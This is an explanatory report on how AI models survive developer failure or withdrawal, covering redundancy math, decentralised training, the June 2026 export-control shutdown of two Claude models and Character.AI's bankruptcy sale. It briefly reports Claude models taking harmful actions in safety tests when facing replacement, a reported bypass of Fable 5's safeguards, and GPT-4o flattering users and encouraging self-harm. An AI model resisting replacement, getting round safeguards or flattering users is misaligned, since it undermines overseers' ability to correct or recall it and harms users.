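# Designing AI systems to outlast their developing institutions and resist central points of failure

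## What an AI system needs in order to outlast its maker

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as those behind chatbots, usually run them on their own servers, and users reach them over the internet without holding a copy. A bankruptcy, a government order or a change of business plan at one company can therefore cut off everyone who relies on a model. Developers, public institutions and volunteer networks have tried to prevent this by storing retired models, publishing models for download, and spreading training and operation across computers owned by many parties. Each approach guards against some losses, but most also make it harder to withdraw a model that turns out to be faulty or dangerous.

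Providers often shut down hosted models. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, and found that 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those papers relied on at least one version that its provider had deprecated, meaning marked for retirement, and 34.3% on at least one that the provider had already shut down. For 1,348 papers, every such model was gone, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official interface. The true figures are probably higher, because many papers give only a product name that nobody can match to a dated version. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested fifteen named models between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and ten of them were gone by 17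 August.

### The parts of a working system

A model's weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output, can't run on their own. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call a model open-weight only if it comes with the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. A working service also needs chips and electricity, money to pay for them, legal permission to operate, and people who notice and fix faults. Rebuilding the model also requires the training data and training code.

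"Outlasting its maker" can then mean three different achievements. The weights survive if an intact, usable copy exists somewhere. The service keeps running if people can still send requests and get answers. The system keeps improving if somebody can correct its errors and bring it up to date. A model can manage the first without the second, and the second without the third. If nobody replaces the missing part, each loss has a different reach:

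| What disappears | Stored weights | Running service | Further improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or tokenizer | Gone or unusable | Ends | Ends, unless someone can retrain |
| Serving software | Intact | Stops until someone rewrites it | Stalls |
| Chips or power | Intact | Stops | Stops |
| Training data and code | Intact | Continues | Shrinks to fine-tuning (further training of the existing model) |
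| People who maintain it | Intact while storage lasts | Continues until something breaks | Stops |
| Money | Intact while someone pays for storage | Stops | Stops |
| Legal permission | Intact unless the law demands deletion | Stops wherever the law reaches | Stops wherever the law reaches |

Even the weights are easier to lose than they look. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues, mid-2000s) describes a large IT company that closed a research lab and asked for copies of its projects on tape. Every bit survived, but by the time other researchers wanted the data, nobody knew what was on which tape, and there was too much to index again. Weights without their tokenizer or a description of the architecture would be in much the same state.

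A hosted model's weights would not be enough to restore the product its users knew. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a commercial service may add hidden instructions, filters, web search and user customisation to the core model, and that the provider rarely discloses how. The model can also change while the product's name stays the same. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.

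Serving software is probably the easiest part for outsiders to replace. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, describes volunteers building inference engines, the programs that run a model, to work with many models. These engines stay in use as individual releases go out of date. Hardware is harder to replace. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) observes that running a large model for many users takes specialised chips, which usually sit in big clusters and cost more than most people or organisations can afford.

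An AI system also needs continued funding. According to Dong and colleagues, providers retire models partly because the cost of keeping them available grows with the number of models they serve. Baker and colleagues call economic faults the biggest threat to digital preservation of any kind, since power, cooling, administration and replacement equipment cost money every year, and a missed budget harms a paper archive far less. Permission to operate a system can disappear faster than funding. In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend two Claude models for all customers.

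### Hosted, open-weight and fully open models

How much of the system outsiders hold depends on how the developer released it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access. At the most closed level, nobody outside the developer can use the model. The next three levels allow use through an app, use through a programming interface, and fine-tuning through such an interface. The last three let people download the weights alone, the weights with data and code under restrictions on use, and all of it without restrictions.

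With a *hosted model*, the weights stay with the provider. With an *open-weight model*, anyone may download the weights, usually without the training data or the full training code. The weights survive as long as somebody keeps a copy, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. A *fully open model* comes with weights, training data and training code, so others could also rebuild it.

The standards differ on what belongs in the package. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) lists seventeen components in three classes. The lowest class includes the architecture, final weights and documentation. The middle class adds inference and training code, and the top class adds datasets and intermediate checkpoints (model states saved during training). *The Open Source AI Definition*, from the Open Source Initiative, counts inference code as part of the model itself. The second approach seems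 better for survival, since a release without inference code depends on outsiders to write it.

*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) offers a sharper test. It represents the making of a model as a graph whose nodes are artifacts, such as a body of text, a training set or a set of weights, and whose edges are the computations that turn some artifacts into others. It calls a model "fully open and sovereign" if and only if an outsider could derive its weights from public sources through steps that are also public. A model fails this test if even one dataset or recipe used to produce it is private.

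Applying the test takes some judgement. Tracing has to stop somewhere, and Lin and colleagues stop at widely used public datasets rather than following every text back to its writer. They require a rebuilt model only to get comparable results on the same tests, because differences in hardware and software make an exact numerical match unlikely. They leave open the case of a public dataset generated with a proprietary model, but suspect it matters whether the model was used once to produce a fixed file or training has to keep calling it. That distinction seems right for longevity, because a saved file can still be used after the company behind the model is gone, when calls to the company's model would fail.

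An organisation that has only a model's weights can fine-tune the model for years, but it cannot rebuild it on a different mix of data or with a different architecture, and it has no assurance that the developer will release a successor on the same terms. Lin and colleagues call this a "dead end". Their remedy is to publish every ingredient of a model, though they acknowledge that this does not give anyone the computing power or expertise to use them. They built their own model from scratch with a handful of graphics processors (GPUs), but it is a reranker, a component that sorts search results, and they consider it unrealistic to compete with an industry laboratory across the board.

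### Why copies fail together

The usual protection against loss is keeping several copies. If each copy of a model has a probability $p$ of disappearing over some period, and the copies fail independently, the probability that all $n$ disappear is $p^n$. With $p$ at 10%, keeping three copies reduces the risk of losing them all to 0.1%.

Real copies are seldom independent. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". If an event that destroys every copy at once has probability $c$, the risk of total loss becomes

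$$P = c + (1-c)\,p^n$$

A common cause of only 2% lifts the figure for three copies from 0.1% to about 2.1%. Further copies barely help:

| Copies | Loss of all, if independent | Loss of all, with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.98% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.098% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.001% |

Nuclear engineers use a closely related formula. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a "beta factor" model that splits each component's failure probability into an independent share and a common share, and assumes that a common event disables every component in the group. Plants now mostly use more detailed models, which allow for two components out of three failing together. The NRC still sees a use for the simple version where information about common causes is scarce, as it very much is for AI models. The 2% above is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real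 figure.

Baker and colleagues add time and repair to the picture. Let $M$ be the average time before one copy fails, $R$ the time it takes to repair, and $r$ the number of copies. A factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 stands for correlation: the smaller it is, the sooner a second failure follows a first. The average time until all copies are gone is roughly

$$M \left(\frac{\alpha M}{R}\right)^{r-1}$$

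For a disk that fails once in 1.4 million hours and takes 20 minutes to restore, each extra copy multiplies the expected time until all copies are lost by about four million if the copies fail independently, but only by ten at the pessimistic end of the range for $\alpha$, the factor that accounts for correlated failures.

They also worry about damage that nobody notices. In one example, two mirrored disks that no one checks have a 79% chance of losing data within 50 years. Checking them three times a year cuts that to 0.8%, but even with those checks, a moderate correlation between the disks' failures ($\alpha = 0.1$) raises it to 7.8%. Model weights left unopened in a vault for a decade could, like the unchecked disks, be damaged without anyone noticing.

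Common causes of failure can also come from outside the machinery. When the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, its work passed correctly to a second site across the river. Chaos in the streets then kept staff from reaching the second site, and eventually it could not keep running unattended. Copies of an AI model can similarly share a storage company, a chip supplier or a legal jurisdiction, and they also share every flaw in the weights.

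### The librarians' answer

Libraries faced a version of this problem a generation ago. They had owned their paper journals, but when publishing moved to the web, they began renting access to the publisher's copy. In 2001 Reich and Rosenthal described LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a response that began at Stanford. Each library runs an inexpensive computer that collects the journals it subscribes to and never deletes them. If the publisher's site goes offline, readers get the library's copy. An early trial with around fifteen machines survived a fire at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

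The machines check one another by holding polls. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes a redesigned version of this process. One machine asks a sample of others to compute a digest, a short fingerprint, of the same volume. If the answers overwhelmingly match its own copy, it waits until the next poll. If they overwhelmingly differ, it fetches a replacement from a machine that disagreed and counts again. If neither side has an overwhelming majority, it alerts a person. The process is deliberately slow, so that an attacker cannot corrupt many copies before someone notices. The design also assumes that libraries run several independently written versions of the software, so that one bug does not affect them all.

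A majority vote needs at least three copies, and LOCKSS's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends at least four, since one may be out of reach at any time. It also advises against putting a whole network on one cloud provider. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* gives the reasoning, asking whether a system is "decentralized, as well as distributed". Copies in many places remain exposed if one organisation, piece of software or administrator controls all of them. Anything with that control is a *central point of failure*, meaning an organisation, machine, key, law or supplier whose loss or decision stops the whole system.

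The programme is still running, and LOCKSS puts its main network at "80 libraries and counting". Its approach only partly applies to AI. A journal article is finished when it is published, and a machine that cost under $800 in 2001 could store five years of a major journal and serve it to readers. A large AI model needs costly hardware to produce every answer, and it goes out of date if nobody corrects it. Keeping many copies will protect the model's weights, but it does much less to keep the service running and nothing to improve the model.

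### Distributed and decentralised training

Improving an AI system requires training, and a distinction like the librarians' applies to training too. Kryś and colleagues complain that policy writers use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably, and propose separate definitions. *Distributed training* runs across several distant sites under one coordinating organisation. *Decentralised training* uses computers contributed by a community and has no central coordinator.

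A two-by-two grid classifies AI training by how many parties contribute computing power and how many locations it occupies. Centralised training uses one party's computing power in one location, as with xAI's Grok 3. Distributed training spreads one party's computing power across many locations, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Decentralised training combines computing power from many parties in many locations, as with INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion weights that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on machines on different continents. The fourth box, for many parties who put their machines in one location, contains a question mark because the case is hypothetical.

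The diagram sets a slightly looser standard for decentralisation than the definition does, because it is based on the number of contributors and locations rather than on who coordinates the work. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised. They name two ways in which control becomes centralised again. In *algorithmic centralisation*, all the machines synchronise their copies of the model through a single server. In *operational centralisation*, an organisation assigns the work and monitors the machines. Either one is a central point of failure, however many volunteers take part. "Decentralised" is therefore best read as a goal that projects approach to different degrees.

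A company that trains a model across five data centres can lose one to a fire and carry on, but if the company goes bankrupt, training stops at all five. A network without a coordinator could in principle lose any member and keep training. Even so, how a model is trained does not determine where it is stored. Hundreds of contributors could train a model whose finished weights end up on one company's server.

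### Preventing loss and keeping recall

Reich and Rosenthal saw it as an advantage of paper libraries that a published work is hard to "unpublish", because nobody can find and destroy every copy. This is clearly good for a scientific journal, but for an AI model it means giving up *recall*, the ability to withdraw the model or replace it with a corrected one everywhere it is in use.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published, the company could not have rolled back the copies people had already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues think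 that removing a dangerous model from a download site hinders casual misuse, but determined people can still find a copy elsewhere.

The redundancy formula shows why the two aims conflict. Recall succeeds only if every holder complies. If each complies independently with a probability of 90%, recall from three holders works 73% of the time, and recall from a hundred holders almost never works. A developer could build in a switch that disables all copies at once, but this would raise $c$ in the formula by adding a common cause of failure, since a court order, a thief or a mistake could trigger it.

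The conflict between preserving a system and being able to destroy it is greatest when anyone can run the system. If a few custodians each keep a sealed copy of a retired model, they can protect its weights quite well and still agree to destroy them, but nobody can use the model while the copies stay sealed.

Four questions bring all this to bear on a particular system:

1. **Which failures does it survive?** The answer should name the event (bankruptcy, fire, court order, loss of funding) and say whether the weights, the service or the capacity to improve comes through it.
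2. **Which central point of failure remains?** Removing one often exposes another. Published weights no longer depend on the developer's servers, but they may still depend on the developer for the next version.
3. **Who can correct it?** Publishing a repaired version is the easy half. For a hosted model the provider can also put the repair in front of every user, while the developer of an open-weight model has to hope that people adopt it.
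4. **Who can stop it?** Some accountable party may be able, in practice, to prevent a model from being trained or run, a property that Kryś and colleagues call "shutdownability". With a hosted model that party is the provider, or a government with power over the provider. Once the weights are public, whoever controls large clusters of chips can still prevent use on a big scale, but not every private copy.

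## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted organisations. Three days later a US government order led the company to switch both off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The episode showed how quickly one decision can end access to a leading AI model, and that a provider can withdraw such a model, change it and put it back.

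### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each exchange. Anthropic said in its launch post that requests touching on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or on copying the model's abilities, would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch. Mythos 5 was for organisations that defend important software, and it came without the cybersecurity safeguards.

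At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping people find software vulnerabilities.

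The order covered foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not call for a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans lost access too because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

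Checking each user's passport would not have been enough, because a company's foreign staff might also reach a model indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists routes including internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that forwards prompts automatically. Both models were already off when Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* at 12:25 the next morning. All other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, kept running.

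### The return

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. DW reported that in return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

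Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Opus 4.8 handles those requests instead. Some users complained that the model had become worse.

Subscribers could also use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and would soon have to buy credits to use it at all. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of the ban's commercial effects, counts these limits among the conditions of the model's return, but they probably had little to do with the order. Anthropic had announced at launch that Fable 5 would leave subscription plans on 23 June because it was unsure it would have enough capacity. By September, the company had made a successor, Fable 5.1, generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new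 models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### Was it an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. He cited two authorities: a rule about military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

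An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the 2018 power before (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The law professor Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that export law had until then affected AI almost entirely through chips.

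The legal difficulty is that users of a hosted model receive its answers but never its weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the Commerce Department's 2016 guidance says "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because users can train a rival on a model's answers, a practice known as distillation. The essay argues that this reply is weak. Programmers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

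Rozenshtein is more generous to the government and finds the legal framework plausible on its face, since some dangerous outputs might count as controlled technology. But he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered such access.

Despite these doubts, Anthropic complied within hours, and a company called Legion Legaltech did not file a court challenge until 23 June. A provider facing criminal penalties will usually obey an order before contesting it, so even an order of doubtful legality can take a hosted model offline.

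### What customers lost

Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and GitHub's coding assistant lost Fable 5 at the same time as Anthropic's own customers, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), and sessions already under way began to fail. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, who complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been trying the model. Most organisations probably suffered only modest damage, since they had had Fable 5 for just three days and could fall back on Opus 4.8.

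The loss of Mythos 5 was more awkward because its users were defending software against attack. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

Greenberg Traurig told clients to find and reroute anything in their systems that still called the two models, including through aliases and automatic fallbacks. The research firm Gartner advised companies to stop tying their most important AI work to a single model or provider.

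The best available figures on switching come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* compared weekly traffic there, measured in tokens (units of text):

| Week in June | Total (trillion tokens) | Anthropic | GLM (Z.ai, China) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 10.5% |
| 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 8.7% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 7.7% |
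| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 7.3% |

The numbers in *Quantitative Analysis* are weak evidence for its conclusion that GLM took Anthropic's customers while Fable 5 was offline, though that conclusion may be partly right. On 16 June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, which would surely have attracted users without any ban. Google also lost share, though its models weren't banned. Anthropic's traffic in the last week was still higher than before Fable 5 came out.

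The zeros for GLM are also wrong, because the same analysis records about 63 billion tokens a day for an older GLM model in early June, nearly 2% of the total. OpenRouter is not typical of big business either. Fortune (2026) reported that the four most-used models there already came from Chinese companies.

### How concentrated the market is

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) puts three providers' share of US enterprise API use at roughly 88%, a widely repeated figure that suggests how many customers a few such orders could reach. An API is the connection through which a customer's software calls a model. The article's author, Hrant Kostanyan, works at Reflection, which develops open-weight models and stands to gain if customers worry about closed ones.

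Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly dominate the market, but the figure of 88% for their combined share is a rough estimate. It comes from Menlo Ventures' *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), published in December, which combined a survey of about 500 US enterprise decision-makers with the firm's own market model. The report gives Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. It describes Anthropic's 40% as a share of spending but the 88% total as a share of usage, and the two can differ considerably when one provider charges more than another. Menlo is also a large investor in Anthropic, as TechBriefly (2025) noted.

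Customers in a concentrated market can still use more than one company's models. The venture capital firm a16z found that 81% of the enterprises it surveyed were testing or using three or more model families. Those customers could probably cope if one provider went bankrupt. A government order is harder to guard against, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American companies and the Commerce Department has power over all three. In the redundancy formula, adding a second American provider raises $n$ but doesn't change $c$.

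### Kill switch or recall

Many observers took the episode as proof that one party can end everyone's access to a model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* makes the point in its title. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the newsletter of Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that when countries see Washington limit access to top models, they have a strong incentive to build their own or turn to less restrictive partners. The newsletter discloses that Ng sits on the board of Amazon, whose researchers' report set off the order.

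The facts support this reading, with some limits. The order covered only two of Anthropic's models and lasted less than three weeks. It also may not have been aimed at foreign customers as such. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the focus on foreign nationals was most likely a by-product of the only legal tool available. A hospital in Britain would have lost the model regardless of the order's aim.

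The same events also look like a successful recall. Somebody reported a fault, and within hours no customer could use the model. Anthropic then changed the safeguards and gave every user the new version at once. As with OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, this was possible only because the model was hosted. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone who disliked the new classifier could have left it out.

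It is much less clear whether this recall made anyone safer. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If so, the order removed an ability that anybody could still get elsewhere. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the bypass as far more serious, saying it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic says government testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That seems inconsistent with an emergency shutdown, but it is the company's own account of the testers' view.

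The order may also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein warned that a control covering Anthropic's foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and Lutnick did not exempt those employees for Mythos 5 until two weeks had passed.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments but objected to the process used in this case. It said such decisions should go through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and complained that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

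Four members of Congress raised similar concerns in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked what standard Commerce had applied, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what would get the order lifted. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

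The government's best answer is that, by Sacks's account, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. A full public process would also have left a possibly dangerous model running for weeks. But Commerce could have acted quickly without secrecy by issuing a short emergency order with written reasons and a fixed date for review. Anthropic's objection seems sound to that extent, though it does not settle whether the models should have stayed up.

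### What survived, and who was in control

The order stopped the service but left the rest of the system intact. The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, and its staff trained a new classifier during the suspension. A bankruptcy would be a much harder test, since it could also remove the staff and the money for servers.

Anthropic remains the central point of failure, and the US government can act through it. Customers who bought Fable 5 from Amazon or Microsoft still depended on Anthropic for the model. Only Anthropic can correct it, and users get every correction whether they want it or not, including the extra false alarms. Either Anthropic or the Commerce Department can take the model offline again, and customers' only recourse is to go to court.

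## When a developer fails or retires a model: Character.AI and Anthropic's preserved weights

Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company kept the service running while it looked for a buyer, but warned users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that without a suitable bid "the platform will be wound down". In bankruptcy, a developer's models also become assets to sell.

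### What was for sale

Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debts and blamed high development costs. The company filed under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. The court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", so a buyer could take the models without the old debts.

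Disney made the first bid, offering $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims. It did not want the app. If nobody else had bid, part of the technology would have survived at Disney, but the service would have closed.

The company offered everything else separately. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) lists the assets from the court filing: the website and apps, all AI models and weights, users' account details and chats, advertising data, the brand and nine patents. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before Character.AI selected it, made the opening bid of $10 million.

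The same bidder won the auction in December. Character.AI's own announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the winning bid at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney also won its licence. Judge Brendan Shannon still has to approve both sales at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, Immersive Holdings, a backup bidder, can buy the platform.

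| Part of the business | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Brand, website, apps and AI models | Pass to Smirks and Pangs |
| Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories | Pass to Smirks and Pangs |
| Accounts of under-18s and their data | Do not pass to Smirks and Pangs |
| Some intellectual property | Disney gets a permanent, non-exclusive licence |
| Liability for users' past conversations | Does not pass, if the court accepts the terms of the November contract |
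| Staff | The November contract obliged the buyer to hire only the company's top lawyer |

The staffing term is a poor sign for the models' future. Smirks and Pangs may well hire the engineers anyway, but it could end up with all the weights but no one who knows how the models were trained.

### The states' objection

In late November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the proposed terms. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with chatbots that posed as therapists. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the main objections were that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests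 to delete data, and could resell the data. In that policy, Character.AI had told users "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

The contract gave users little protection. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the template for bidders contained none of the nine conditions the states had set in October. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the signed version added promises from Character.AI about consent and age checks, but that these expired on completion of the sale. The signed version also required a court order letting the chats move without users' further consent.

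The auction result excludes under-18 accounts, which meets one of the states' demands, though the chats of a child who registered as an adult would presumably still pass to the buyer. The press release also describes Smirks and Pangs as committed to high safety and privacy standards, but the November contract did not bind the buyer to any such standards.

Removing children's data from the models is much harder. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that deleting chats does not erase what a model learned from them, and wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. The states asked Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, ordered companies to destroy models, the most complete kind of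 recall. In 2022, for example, it required WW International to destroy any model built on data improperly collected from children under 13.

### An owner nobody chose

Neither Character.AI's users nor the people who trained its models could choose the new owner. A company in Chapter 11 has to seek a good return for its creditors, so the best offer usually wins. The buyer might run the models, retrain them for something else or put them in storage. Publishing the weights would better protect them against loss, but would probably lower their sale price.

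Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial sponsor confidential because disclosure might reveal its investment strategy, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Shannon let the bid go forward only if the company named the sponsor. Dupré (2026) identifies the sponsor as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

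A bankruptcy sale can therefore preserve a model fairly well, but it does much less to ensure that the next owner is competent to maintain it or has good plans for it.

### Anthropic's promise to keep retired weights

Healthy companies also retire models, usually to free computing power for new ones. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

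It gives four reasons:

- In safety tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic hopes that a gentler form of retirement will make this less likely.
- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

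Before retiring each model, Anthropic also interviews it about its use and preferences, and stores the record with the weights. Anthropic does not promise to act on the answers.

A 2026 update went further for one model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January but kept it available to paying subscribers and, by request, to developers. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it is not committing to do the same for every model. The update did not change how long the original promise lasts. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says only that it "hopes" to make other retired models publicly available again at some point.

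The promise lists no exceptions, though its wording leaves out models that Anthropic never released and hardly used. It covers weights but doesn't mention the tokenizer or serving software, although one stated purpose is to be able to bring models back. It also doesn't specify how many copies exist or who checks them.

The largest gap in Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights is what happens if the company ceases to exist. The words "at minimum" allow longer storage but don't promise it, and the text does not mention bankruptcy, a merger or a sale. Character.AI's privacy policy was also a public promise, but the company still put users' chats up for auction. A buyer of Anthropic's assets would surely want its newest models, but might delete the old ones to save money or avoid legal risk.

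In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the writer Mowshowitz praised the commitment as going beyond anything at other AI labs, but said much more work was needed to give people practical access to old models.

### Stored weights and a running service

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner and protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. This was easy because the company still had the weights and the servers to run them.

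On 13 February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, after saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably several hundred thousand people, and some of them campaigned to get it back. OpenAI may well have kept the weights, but that would not have helped people who could no longer talk to the model.

There was also a case for retiring GPT-4o. An April 2025 update made it flatter users excessively, and plaintiffs in several lawsuits allege that it encouraged delusions or suicide. Some of the people who most wanted it back may have been at risk of these harms.

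Cost explains much of why a developer might store a model but not keep it running. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing one copy costs about $480 a year. To answer questions, the model must be loaded into the memory of specialised chips. Sixteen chips with 141 gigabytes each would just hold it. Renting them at $2.50 per chip per hour costs about $350,000 a year, roughly 700 times the cost of storage, not counting extra capacity for more users.

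A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post suggested restarting old models from time to time as a compromise. Another objected that this would have most of the costs of running them permanently. The first reader replied that a monthly run would take very little computing power, unless reinstalling the old software proved difficult. That seems right about the computing power, but difficulty with the software would be a reason to do the restarts, since they would reveal a missing tokenizer or an obsolete driver while people who remember the system are still around to fix it.

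### Escrow

Businesses that depend on a supplier's software can protect themselves against the supplier's failure through *escrow*, a long-standing arrangement in which the supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent. A contract lists the events, such as bankruptcy or the end of support, that oblige the agent to give the customer a copy. Some agents now offer the service for AI models. Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code also lets customers who hold a licence keep their rights to the software, including rights under a related escrow agreement, even if the bankrupt supplier abandons the licence.

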